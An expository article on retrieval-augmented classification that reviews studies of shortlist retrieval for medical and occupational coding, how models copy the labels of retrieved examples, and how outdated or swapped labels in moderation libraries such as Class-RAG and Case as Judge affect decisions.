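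Leaving the list out is risky because models remember codes imperfectly. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a test in which a model received the official descriptions of the right codes but had to write the codes itself. It reached an F1 of only 44%, because it wrote near misses such as M54.50 where the reference had M54.5. (M54.50 is one of the codes that replaced M54.5 in October 2021, so the model may have remembered a different year's list.)

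Most systems therefore work in two stages. A retriever picks a shortlist, often of about ten codes, and the model chooses one or, if the prompt allows it, none. A hospital note can mention a dozen conditions, and a single search for the whole note would probably miss some. *KREL* first has a model pick out each condition and rewrite it as a query, then searches for each one separately. For example, "CKD stage 3b" becomes "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b".

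### How the hit rate limits accuracy

Let h be the hit rate, s the model's accuracy when the right label is on the shortlist, and u its accuracy when the right label is missing. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=h\,s+(1-h)\,u$$

If the model must choose from the list, u is zero. It is also zero if the model may answer "none", because "none" is not the right label, although a person can spot it more easily than a wrong code. Only a model that can write a label from outside the list can still give the right one when the search has missed it.

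Suppose the shortlist includes the correct label for 93% of inputs (h = 0.93), the model chooses that label 90% of the time when it is there (s = 0.90), and the model is never right when it is missing (u = 0). Accuracy is then 0.93 × 0.90 = 0.837. Of every 100 inputs, the search misses the correct label for 7, and the model chooses the wrong label for about 9 more. A perfect search would raise accuracy to 0.90 and a perfect choice would raise it to 0.93, so improving the choice could help more. If h were 0.70 instead, the search would miss 30 and the model would choose wrongly for only 7, so a better model could raise accuracy by at most 7 percentage points.

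A longer shortlist raises h but gives the model more wrong labels to consider, which can lower s. If a longer list raised h from 0.93 to 0.97, accuracy would improve only if s stayed above 0.837/0.97 = 0.863. With u at zero, a shortlist improves accuracy only if h × s exceeds the accuracy the model would reach without it.

### Primary-care codes

*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of how well models choose from a shortlist. It uses the International Classification of Primary Care, which has about 1,300 categories by the researchers' count. The inputs were 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that users had typed into a search engine for the codes. The search results came from a library of 73,563 clinical expressions, each linked to a code. Thirty-three models from 2024 and 2025 received the same prompt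 with the top 10, 20, 50 or 100 results, and some also received the top 200. Each model had to return one code, or an empty answer if nothing fitted.

The researchers scored the models with an unusual version of F1. A wrong code counts as a false positive, and a blank counts as a false negative only if a right code was on the list. A blank after a failed search costs nothing, so the scores look high compared with plain accuracy. Always taking the first search result (a direct nearest-neighbour vote with k = 1) has an F1 of 0.804, but it is right for only 67% of the expressions. The published scores imply the following counts:

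| Method | F1 | Right code | Wrong code | No code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search result, no model | 0.804 | 294 | 143 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 10 results | 0.765 | 254 | 57 | 126 |
| GPT-4o, 100 results | 0.807 | 280 | 67 | 90 |
| o3, 10 results | 0.869 | 326 | 75 | 36 |
| GPT-4.5, 100 results | 0.874 | 325 | 74 | 38 |

GPT-4.5, which had the highest F1, found 31 more correct codes than using the first search result did, and made about half as many errors. At their best list lengths, 28 models beat this baseline and five, all small, did not.

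With ten results, GPT-4o had a lower F1 than simply taking the first search result, because it left 99 expressions blank even though a right code was on the list. However, it assigned only 57 wrong codes, compared with 143 for the search engine alone. This F1 penalizes a wrong code and a needless blank equally, but a clinic that passes blanks to a human coder might reasonably prefer GPT-4o.

Most models made the opposite mistake and chose a code when none on the list was suitable. For example, when one user had typed only the letter "m", DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, reasoned through the search results and chose mania.

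Longer lists helped some large models a little and badly hurt one of the smallest. As the list grew from 10 to 100 results, GPT-4.5's F1 rose from 0.856 to 0.874, while that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 0.512 to 0.131. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model, fell from 0.842 to 0.813. Even 200 results took only about 4,000 tokens, so the declines were not caused by a lack of context space.

The scores imply that a right code was among the first ten results for about 92% of expressions and among the first 100 for about 94%, so the extra results could add little. De Almeida and colleagues also simulated an ideal retriever by scoring only the expressions for which the search had found a right code. With ten results, o3's F1 rose from 0.869 to 0.892, and no model's best score improved by more than about 4%.

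When the list contained a right code, o3 chose correctly about 80% of the time. At that rate, a perfect search would raise its plain accuracy from 75% to about 80%, while perfect choices from the existing lists would raise it to 92%. For these short expressions, the search is already good, and the model's choice is the weaker stage.

### Occupations

Job descriptions are harder to code, and the losses are larger at every stage. Langezaal and colleagues tested their system, OPERAG, on 36,062 descriptions from AsiaLymph, a study of lymphoma in Eastern Asia. OPERAG used Qwen3-14B, a 2025 language model that runs on an ordinary computer, which matters because job histories are often confidential. It assigned the right code to 42.6% of descriptions at the most detailed level and to 70.7% at the broadest.

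Three earlier coding tools scored between 17.7% and 26.0% at the detailed level on the same data. The comparison favours OPERAG because it was given each person's job title, tasks, employer and the employer's main product, while the earlier tools were given only the job title.

Langezaal and colleagues did not test the model without retrieval, but they report how often the right code survived each stage:

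| Stage | Right code present |
|---|---|
| Top 30 search results | 87.8% |
| Best five after the model reorders them | 69.4% |
| Final choice | 42.6% |

Of every 100 descriptions, about 12 lose the correct code in the search, 18 in the cut from 30 codes to five, and 27 in the final choice. The cut therefore loses more correct codes than the search, even though reordering the candidates first helps. The five codes kept after reordering include the correct one about 70% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the search engine's own first five.

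OPERAG's final choice adds little accuracy. The code that the model ranked first when reordering was right in 41.4% of cases, only 1.2 points below the final result, even though the system runs both steps five times and takes a majority vote. The first search result was right in 34.5% of cases, 8.5 points above the best earlier tool. About half of OPERAG's lead over that tool therefore comes from the search and the fuller job information, before the model reorders the codes.

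Better search could not fix some of the remaining errors. OPERAG labelled only 2.3% of bookkeepers correctly and labelled more than half of them as accounting and bookkeeping clerks. Its prompts included expert coding rules for such pairs, but the rules can't help when a description omits the skill level. OPERAG also labelled only 2.3% of directors and chief executives correctly. ISCO-88 distinguishes them from general managers by company size, which the descriptions rarely mention. Langezaal and colleagues suspect that the human coders looked the companies up.

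Pairs of coding centres agreed on 51 to 56% of AsiaLymph's detailed codes, and Langezaal and colleagues describe OPERAG as approaching that level. But this compares OPERAG's accuracy against the final code with agreement between two coders, whose disagreements a third coder settled. If the third coder always sided with one of the first two, an average coder would have matched the final code about 75 to 78% of the time, so OPERAG is probably further behind people than the published comparison suggests.

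Whether a wrong code matters depends on how it is used. Health researchers convert occupation codes into estimates of what people were exposed to at work, and many neighbouring codes lead to the same estimate. Across 12 kinds of exposure, OPERAG's codes led to the same estimate as the human codes for 89.9 to 98.6% of descriptions. But high agreement is easy to reach because most jobs involve no exposure to any given substance. Among people whom the human codes marked as exposed to aromatic solvents, OPERAG's codes missed 27%.

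### One label at a time

A model can also consider the candidate labels one at a time instead of comparing them in one list. Walshe, Moon and colleagues developed this method for JPMorgan Chase and call it Retrieval Augmented Classification in *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration* (2025). The retriever ranks the labels by how closely their names and descriptions match the message. The model then answers yes or no to each label in that order and stops at its first yes. The full version goes through every label if necessary, while a truncated version stops after a few, usually five, and leaves the message unlabelled if the model has accepted none of them.

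They tested it on Banking77 with Mistral-7B:

| Method | Macro-F1 | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|
| All labels and descriptions in one prompt | 4.0% | 3.0 |
| One label at a time, random order | 58.4% | 42.5 |
| One label at a time, ranked | 68.3% | 18.8 |
| First five ranked labels only | 73.4% | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement came from asking separate questions, which raised F1 by 54 points even with the labels in random order. Ranking the labels added another 10 points and more than halved the time. The score of 4.0% reflects this model and prompt more than the number of labels, because the newer and smaller Qwen3.5-4B did far better on the same collection with all the label names in one prompt.

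Ranking improves accuracy because every wrong label that the model considers before the right one is another chance for a mistaken yes. If the model accepts the right label with probability t and each wrong one with probability f, and its answers are independent, it correctly labels a message whose right label is in position r with probability

$$t\,(1-f)^{\,r-1}$$

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is 0.90 for a right label in first place, 0.59 in fifth place and 0.12 in twentieth. The method also never compares two plausible labels directly, so it can assign a message to a broad label near the top when a narrower one is correct. Walshe and colleagues saw this with news articles, many of which the model wrongly accepted as "World News".

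Walshe and colleagues left unlabelled messages out of the F1 calculation, so the truncated version's higher F1 doesn't mean it labels more messages correctly. On Banking77, it labelled 88.7% of messages and got 74.7% of those right. That is 66% of all messages, about the same as the full version's 67%. Stopping early withheld many wrong labels and almost no right ones, which is useful if someone checks the unlabelled messages.

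On the bank's own data, with 61 categories, stopping after five labels was not accurate enough for the business. The model labelled 70.7% of messages and was right on 61.5% of those. When the researchers considered only the first label and required five runs to agree, accuracy rose to 82.2%, but the model labelled only 35.5% of messages, and the number labelled correctly fell by about a third. This may still suit a bank that wants clean training data and has plenty of messages.

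### Diagnosis codes

A recent study of diagnosis coding has a hit rate close to the one in the worked example. Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026), in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, assigned three-character codes to short diagnoses written in Russian. Their shortlist came from a classifier trained on 8,552 labelled diagnoses rather than from a similarity search alone. They tested the system on 1,511 others:

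| Method | Accuracy | Share of cases sent to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's first choice | 74.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B chooses from ten codes | 80.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no shortlist | 81.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B on selected cases only | 82.1% | 32% |
| Selected cases plus a second ranking of the codes | 83.2% | 32% |

The ten candidates included the right code for 93.05% of diagnoses. Qwen chose the right code for 80.41% of all diagnoses, which is 86.4% of those whose list contained it (80.41/93.05). As in the primary-care test, better choices could improve accuracy more than a better search. Choosing correctly from every list that contained the right code would add 12.6 points, while a search that always found the right code would add 6.0 points if Qwen chose correctly at the same rate.

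Sending Qwen only some of the cases made the system 1.7 points more accurate than sending all of them, a gain of about 26 diagnoses. A small trained model predicts which diagnoses Qwen is likely to improve, and the others keep the classifier's answer. On the cases held back, then, Qwen would have introduced more errors than it corrected. These errors are harmful flips, although here the change is from the classifier's label to the language model's.

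GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better without a shortlist than Qwen did with one, getting nine more diagnoses right. The two models differ so much that this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of shortlists. To gain from this shortlist, GPT-5.6 Sol would have to choose correctly from more than 81.01/93.05 = 87.1% of the lists that contain the right code. A model that strong might well do so, but Kopanichuk and colleagues did not test it with the shortlist.

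The contents of the library can matter more than the model. In *RuCCoD*, Nesterov, Sakhovskiy and colleagues (2025) also worked on Russian diagnoses, and had Llama-3-8B choose from the 15 library entries nearest to each phrase. F1 was 0.056 with a library built from medical research abstracts, whose terms come from a terminology that maps poorly onto diagnosis codes. With an official dictionary of diagnosis codes it was 0.371, and adding phrases that doctors had already coded raised it to 0.458. A fine-tuned encoder did better than any of these, at 0.525.

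### Missing comparisons and disputed codes

Few of these benchmarks run the same model without a shortlist, so most don't show what the shortlist contributes. OPERAG has no such test, although the titles of ISCO-88's 390 detailed groups would fit easily in a prompt. De Almeida and colleagues name GPT-4o without search as a baseline but report no score for it. In *Multimodal Dual-Encoder Retrieval for Automated ICD Coding*, Bohra and Bohra (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet reorder retrieved codes. They report only that ranking quality rose from 65% to 71%, not how many codes would be right with or without the search.

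Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, did run the comparison. Three models assigned ICD-10-CM codes to 150 American hospital discharge summaries, first from memory and then with tools for searching the official index and reading the coding rules. With the tools, a model could submit only codes that its searches had found. The scores are F1 over all the codes in each group, where rare codes are those that appear at most 100 times in a large training collection:

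| Model | Rare codes, from memory | Rare codes, with search | Common codes, from memory | Common codes, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.182 | 0.354 | 0.498 | 0.577 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.153 | 0.281 | 0.566 | 0.546 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.134 | 0.304 | 0.513 | 0.554 |

Search roughly doubled scores on rare codes. It changed scores on common codes much less, and slightly lowered Qwen's. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gain on rare codes came mostly from fewer wrong codes. Its precision rose from 12.7% to 31.7%, while its recall rose only from 32.2% to 39.9%.

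The weak stage can also differ between kinds of code. Each summary has several codes, so here h is the share of true codes that the search finds, and h × s limits recall. On a separate set of notes about injuries and their causes, between 66% and 86% of the codes the models missed, depending on the type, had never appeared in any search, so improving the final choice would achieve little for these codes. For example, coding rules require a code for the place where an injury happened, but the note may contain nothing that would prompt a search for one.

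All the scores also depend on reference codes that experts dispute. When three medical experts coded the test records for *RuCCoD*, at least two of them agreed on only half of the codes that anyone had proposed. For AsiaLymph, coders worked from the original Chinese descriptions using a different national classification, and the researchers then converted the codes to ISCO-88. OPERAG used English translations of the descriptions. For 7% of the descriptions, the reference code is only the broad group "market gardeners and crop growers". OPERAG's code matched it only 3.9% of the time and was often for a more specific kind of grower. Langezaal and colleagues attribute this to the model giving too much detail, but they also note that coders sometimes assign a broad code when a study doesn't need more detail.

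A model can also be marked wrong for relying on the library. One of the primary-care queries was "trombose venosa cerebral", a blood clot in the veins of the brain. The reference codes were for stroke and other cerebrovascular disease, but the library linked an almost identical expression to a code for neurological infections. DeepSeek-R1 considered the stroke code but rated the library's entry as the closer match and chose the infection code.

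## Experiments that change the labels of retrieved examples

DeepSeek-R1 assigned an infection code to a blood clot in the brain because an almost identical expression in the library had that code. Copying can also produce right answers, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is copying the labels of retrieved examples or applying the written rules. The difference appears only when the library's labels conflict with the rules, for example after an organisation changes its policy.

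Researchers can create such a disagreement on purpose by changing the labels of the retrieved examples without changing the texts, their order or the rest of the prompt. In the double-charge example, swapping Billing and Cancellation on the five past tickets turns a 3 to 2 majority for Cancellation into a 3 to 2 majority for Billing. A model that applies the company's rule answers Billing both times, while one that copies the majority switches from Cancellation to Billing and becomes right by accident. So it helps to count how often answers change with the labels, as well as how often they are correct.

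If a model's answer stays the same when the example labels change, the model may be using the codebook, or it may know from ordinary usage that a double charge is a billing matter. To distinguish these explanations, researchers also swap the codebook's definitions, so that Cancellation covers payments and refunds while Billing covers ending a subscription. With no examples in the prompt, a model that follows the codebook would then answer Cancellation, and one that relies on the category names would still answer Billing.

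### Random examples and near neighbours

An influential early paper, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), suggested that the labels on examples hardly matter. It tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, with 16 labelled examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones typically lowered scores by less than five points, and lowered classification scores by 2.6 points on average. The examples still helped, because they showed the model which labels were possible, what the texts looked like and how to format an answer.

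Unlike random labels, which contain no pattern to learn, reversed labels teach a consistent wrong rule. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) reversed every label in prompts for tasks with two categories. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If the model had reversed all its original answers, it would have scored 9.7%, so it followed the reversed rule most of the time. Smaller models stayed near or above 50%, as did instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM, which had been trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. Among the ordinary versions of PaLM, the largest drop was to 31%.

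*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight newer, small open models (1 to 12 billion parameters), but its results are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly when the prompt contained eight correctly labelled reviews, and 47.4% when those labels were reversed. The second score could mean that the model followed the reversed labels about half the time, or that it guessed. The paper concludes that small models cannot learn a reversed rule, partly because their "override rate" was exactly zero. But that measure counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible, so it is always zero.

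Min and colleagues and Krishna Kumar drew their examples at random, but a retriever picks the examples most like the input. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of examples on three collections of reviews. Random labels did little harm to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, when the examples were random too, but they lowered accuracy substantially when the examples were the input's nearest neighbours. The researchers then added the input itself, with a wrong label, to the examples. GPT-J repeated the wrong label 73.9% of the time, and GPT-NeoX, a larger model, did so 81.7% of the time. Lyu and colleagues call this the copying effect. It reconciles their result with the earlier one, because retrieval selects the examples whose labels a model is most likely to copy.

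Copying the neighbours' labels does no harm when those labels are right for the input, and similarity search tends to find texts that share the input's label. In *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), however, only 30.9% of the examples chosen by similarity had the same label as the input.

*In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) tested in more detail what models take from retrieved examples. One experiment shuffled the labels among the retrieved texts, which keeps the mix of labels about the same, so a vote among those labels would hardly change. Yet on HWU64, a collection of user requests with 64 labels, shuffling lowered accuracy more than any other change tested, so the models were matching particular texts to their labels and not just counting which label appeared most. Accuracy fell further as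 the number of shuffled examples grew, and larger models lost more than smaller ones.

Neighbours' labels are more useful for some tasks than others. With ten library examples per category, copying the label of the nearest one gave 75.5% accuracy on HWU64, compared with 91.7% for Llama 2 70B with a full prompt of retrieved examples. On GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled by emotion, copying the nearest label gave a macro-F1 of only 11.0%, compared with 37.8% for the best result with Llama 2 70B. Two comments about the same event can express different emotions, so the label of a similar comment is a poor guide and performance depends mostly on the model.

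Some evidence also suggests that more capable models can resist a bad label. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, repeated the experiment of including the input itself in the prompt with labels attached, using texts labelled for emotions and moral values. When the attached labels were random, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B gave answers on an emotion dataset that were closer to the original human labels than to the random ones. Smaller models copied the random labels more. The researchers use these failures to copy to find mistakes in human labelling. But a random emotion label is often plainly absurd, such as "joy" on a message of grief, while a library entry that became wrong when the policy changed doesn't look strange.

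### How much of the gain a simple vote can explain

Mishra and colleagues, whose November 2026 study supplied the Plaid Cymru prompt, combine these methods in the most complete test so far. Of their three collections, the manifesto sentences have 49 categories, the protest reports eight in the codebook and the reports of political violence 12. The main models are Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. The table shows weighted F1 on the test data:

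| Task and model | Codebook only | Codebook and random examples | Codebook and nearest examples | Nearest examples only | Vote among nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, Mistral | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.551 | 0.555 | 0.515 |
| Protests, Mistral | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.677 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| Violence, Mistral | 0.548 | 0.635 | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.760 |
| Manifestos, Llama | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.570 | 0.610 | 0.515 |
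| Protests, Llama | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.639 | 0.685 | 0.649 |
| Violence, Llama | 0.704 | 0.732 | 0.806 | 0.805 | 0.760 |

Retrieved examples improved both models' scores a lot on manifestos and violence reports. On protest reports, they helped Mistral slightly and made Llama slightly worse. Random examples gave lower scores than the nearest ones in every case, so most of the benefit came from the search. But random examples sometimes helped too, and on violence reports they gave Mistral more than a third of its total gain.

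Once the model had examples, the codebook's written definitions added surprisingly little. In five of the six rows, the nearest examples alone scored higher than the same examples with the codebook, and in the sixth the two scores were practically equal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that examples help a model apply the definitions, since the examples work just as well without the definitions.

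The direct nearest-neighbour vote supports the same conclusion. It recovered 75% of Mistral's gain on manifestos and 93% on violence reports (74% and 88% on development data). Mishra and colleagues leave out the protest reports, where the gain is too small for a share of it to mean much. Their summary reports 74 to 93% without naming the model, but this range applies only to Mistral. Based on the published scores, the vote recovers about 35% of Llama's gain on manifestos and 55% on violence reports. Llama starts and ends with higher scores than Mistral, so the same vote explains less of its improvement.

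A high share means that a vote among the neighbours' labels could have produced most of Mistral's improvement without a language model. It does not prove that Mistral copied the labels, because a vote and a model can reach similar scores while getting different texts right.

The models were most useful where the neighbours disagreed. In the quarter of manifesto sentences where the two leading labels had the closest support, the vote was right 28.9% of the time, Mistral 47.6% and Llama 49.2%. Where all eight neighbours had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time, Mistral 83.1% and Llama 89.2%. So when a model's answer differs from a unanimous vote on this task, the model is usually wrong. These figures come from development data, and small subsets can be unrepresentative, but in the other two collections the vote also matched or beat both models whenever the neighbours were unanimous.

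Some of the gain on manifestos depends on the library containing sentences closely related to the test sentence. All eight examples in the Plaid Cymru prompt mention Plaid Cymru by name. When Mishra and colleagues excluded sentences from the same manifesto, Mistral's F1 fell from 0.551 to 0.483 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.524, a loss of roughly half of what retrieval had added. A researcher who has already coded part of a manifesto can expect the full benefit, but one starting on a new party's manifesto should expect less.

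Relying on neighbours also hurts performance on rare categories. Only 12% of development reports labelled DEMONSTRATION had that label among their ten neighbours. On the protest test set, adding examples to the codebook lowered Llama's macro-F1 from 0.480 to 0.411, a much larger drop than in weighted F1. Retrieving two examples from every category guarantees that rare ones appear, but it did worse overall. On manifestos, this put 98 examples in the prompt, and Mistral's F1 was 0.513, compared with 0.551 when it was given the eight nearest examples.

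### Swapping two labels

To find out whether the models were following the neighbours' labels, Mishra and colleagues swapped one pair of labels on the retrieved examples in each collection. The table shows how many of the model's answers within that pair moved to the other label after the swap:

| Prompt | Manifestos: welfare and environmentalism | Protests: protest and rally | Violence: assassination and terrorism |
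|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, examples only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral, examples and codebook | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama, examples only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama, examples and codebook | 9% | 20% | 79% |

Since the texts stayed the same, the labels must have caused these changes. Without a codebook, Llama followed the swapped labels more often than Mistral, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models learn reversed rules more readily. With the correct codebook, Llama mostly did not follow the swapped labels on manifestos and protests. Part of this difference may come from the list of valid labels, which only the prompts with the codebook included.

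On violence reports, however, the codebook gave almost no protection. Swapping the labels lowered Llama's F1 from 0.806 to 0.430 even though the prompt included the correct definitions. That is far below the 0.704 it reached with the codebook and no examples. One possible reason is that the swapped labels were more plausible here. A militant group's killing of a politician could reasonably count as either assassination or terrorism, whereas "environmentalism" is clearly wrong for a sentence about pensions. Another is that the violence prompts held 20 examples, while the others held eight or ten. Three pairs of labels are too few to separate these explanations.

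The drop in F1 depends on how common the swapped categories are, so it isn't comparable across collections. The two categories make up about 18% of manifesto sentences, 51% of violence reports and 87% of protest reports. The swap also gives every retrieved example from these categories the wrong label. Mishra and colleagues did not test isolated mistakes, and a single wrong label among 20 presumably lowers F1 less.

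### When the definitions change

Changing only the codebook had much less effect. Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition to a different label and asked the models to classify with no examples. Mistral gave the new codebook's label for 11% of protest reports, 13% of violence reports and 3% of manifesto sentences. It gave the original label more often, for 56%, 21% and 30% respectively. Many of the other answers matched neither codebook.

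Fine-tuning on the original labels made Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B choose the old label 5 to 29 percentage points more often, depending on the model and task, but did not reliably make them follow the new definitions more often. Their F1 with the original codebook rose, so a researcher who looked only at that score would think the models had become better at applying the codebook.

This test is harsh because a codebook that calls a rally a "strike" contradicts ordinary English, and no organisation would write one. Real policy changes usually move the boundary of a category but keep its name and most of its meaning, and this experiment does not show how well models follow such changes. It does show that a good score with a codebook in the prompt is weak evidence that the model is applying the codebook.

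The last set of experiments puts a changed codebook together with retrieved examples. Here only two definitions trade places, using the same pairs as before. The F1 scores count an answer as right if it follows the new codebook:

| Task and model | New codebook, no examples | New codebook, old labels on examples | New codebook, new labels on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, Mistral | 0.325 | 0.415 | 0.529 |
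| Protests, Mistral | 0.349 | 0.221 | 0.567 |
| Violence, Mistral | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.739 |
| Manifestos, Llama | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.563 |
| Protests, Llama | 0.470 | 0.279 | 0.597 |
| Violence, Llama | 0.562 | 0.392 | 0.793 |

The middle column shows the results when the codebook is updated but the library of labeled examples is not. In three of the six rows, including both for protests, the outdated examples were worse than no examples. In the other three they still helped, because the labels for the other categories were still correct. On manifestos, for example, the change affects fewer than one sentence in five.

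Relabelling the examples raised F1 in every row, and doubled it for Llama on violence reports. The new scores were close to those under the original codebook, though usually lower. The gain was larger when every definition, rather than just two, moved to a different label. Mistral's F1 was then between 0.021 and 0.025 with the old labels on the examples and between 0.485 and 0.704 with the new ones. A model that ignored the definitions and copied the labels of the examples would also score well, so the high scores don't show that the models had started to use the codebook.

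Familiar category names explain part of the problem. When Mishra and colleagues replaced them with neutral identifiers, Llama's F1 with the new codebook and old example labels rose from 0.279 to 0.454 on protests and from 0.433 to 0.538 on manifestos. It rose only from 0.392 to 0.418 on violence reports, where the examples seem to have had a stronger influence than the names.

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B are well behind the models that companies use in late 2026, and newer models may give more weight to written rules. The results of Chochlakis and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at rejecting absurd labels. Whether they are also better at rejecting plausible but outdated labels is still unknown, but could easily be tested with the same swaps.

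### Class-RAG and its reversed library

In content moderation, engineers have treated the influence of retrieved labels as an advantage. Staff can adjust Meta's Class-RAG, a 2024 system, by editing its library of examples. The system has four parts: an embedding model, the library of safe and unsafe examples, a search module, and a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to classify the input. Each library entry stores a prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label. For each input, the search returns the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. A vote among the four would always tie, so the model has to determine which pair the input resembles more.

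Chen and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and equals 1 for a classifier that ranks every unsafe item above every safe one. On a clean test set from the same source as its training data, Class-RAG scored 1.000, as did the same Llama model fine-tuned without retrieval, so retrieval could not improve the score. Class-RAG did slightly better when the researchers disguised the test prompts with typing errors, odd punctuation and similar tricks, averaging 0.938 against 0.908.

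The benefit was much clearer on I2P++, an outside collection that mixes unsafe prompts for image generators with harmless picture captions. With its original library, Class-RAG scored only 0.229. After Chen and colleagues added examples from outside data, including a separate part of I2P++, the score rose to 0.791 without any retraining. Including disguised prompts, the average rose from 0.235 to 0.677. (The paper's table prints this last average as 0.912, but its own rows average 0.677, the figure given in the text.)

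On this collection, the model did worse with the original library than with no examples in the prompt, where the average was 0.303. It had learned to compare each input with its neighbours, and neighbours from the wrong kind of data misled it. A company may need to check a library that improves accuracy on one stream of content before applying it to another.

Chen and colleagues then reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. Class-RAG changed its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the truly safe items, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.29% of the truly unsafe ones. They present this as a strong ability to follow the library, and attribute the difference between the two rates to Llama 3's safety training.

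The counts also allow a less favourable interpretation, because with the reversed library the model labelled about 93% of all items unsafe, regardless of their content. It may have followed the new labels when those labels were "unsafe", or it may have defaulted to "unsafe" whenever the examples made no sense. Either way, the library works much better for tightening a policy than for relaxing one. An operator can expect a quick result from adding an example to block a new slur, but adding safe examples to stop the system from blocking sex education may change little. Attaching explanations to those examples might help.

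### Updating a policy through the library

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer moderation system that removes the language model from the final decision. It was developed at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company behind RedNote. A trained model first turns each post, including its images and video, into a structured summary that preserves the most suspicious phrases. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar past cases. Each case votes for its current label only if the new post meets that case's own similarity threshold. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human moderator. Because the verdict is a direct nearest-neighbour vote among the qualifying cases, relabelling those cases is sure to change the votes.

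Lu and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then simulated a change of policy by adding exemptions, for example for legal education and for factual discussion of one individual. This changed the labels of 10,000 posts without changing the posts themselves. The table gives recall averaged over the four levels:

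| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B with the policy, no examples | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B with examples, library not updated | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| *Case as Judge*, library updated | 83.9% | 82.8% |

With the outdated library (second row), recall fell by 11 points, compared with about four for the same model without examples, so most of the loss probably came from outdated labels rather than from the new policy being harder to apply. The outdated library was still better than none. About four in five of its labels were still correct, and the model without examples was weak to begin with. Together with the results on political text, this suggests that the harm from outdated labels depends on how much of the incoming material the policy change affects and how well the model performs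 without examples.

Class-RAG also lost about 12 points. Its library can be edited, but Lu and colleagues do not say whether they relabelled it for this test. If they did not, the loss is another example of staleness. If they did, the loss may reflect the problem seen with the reversed library, because the exemptions relaxed the policy and Class-RAG does not readily reclassify content from unsafe to safe.

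The comparison somewhat favours the new method. The researchers work for the company, built the benchmark and chose how to set up the competing systems. More importantly, the updated library had the right new label for every affected case, because moderators had already labelled all the posts under both policies. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 labels had to be corrected. *Case as Judge* calls this adaptation "training-free", and the model does not need retraining, but someone still has to relabel the examples.

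Lu and colleagues recommend finding the affected cases with a similarity search and a keyword search, then having moderators review the results. Both searches can miss cases. An exemption for discussing one individual depends on whether a post generalises to a whole sex, which no keyword search can detect, and posts that qualify can have nearly identical embeddings to posts that don't. Any affected case that the moderators overlook keeps its old label and, when retrieved, still biases the classification toward the old policy.

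Hurried additions can also unbalance the library. Lu and colleagues kept the library the same size but made the most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest. Macro-F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Filling the library with near-duplicates had a similar effect. A team that responds to each new abuse by adding dozens of similar unsafe examples could gradually bias the vote towards "unsafe" for any input close to those examples. Class-RAG guards against this by always retrieving two safe and two unsafe neighbours, but this also discards information when an input's neighbours really are mostly safe or mostly unsafe.

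The library is therefore part of the policy, even if the organisation thinks of it as data. Anyone who can edit the entries can change the classifier's decisions, by mistake or on purpose, without changing the model or the written rules. A codebook usually has an owner, a date and a record of changes, and the labelled examples need the same. The organisation can test whether the examples are current by taking some texts whose correct label changed under the new policy and classifying them with and without retrieval. If the model gives the new label without the examples and the old label with them, the library is out of date.

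## Experiments that add irrelevant or merely related text

Retrieved text can change a label even when it contains no labels and no facts about the input. To measure this, researchers classify each text twice, the second time with added text that should make no difference, and count how often the label changes:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{inputs whose label changes}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

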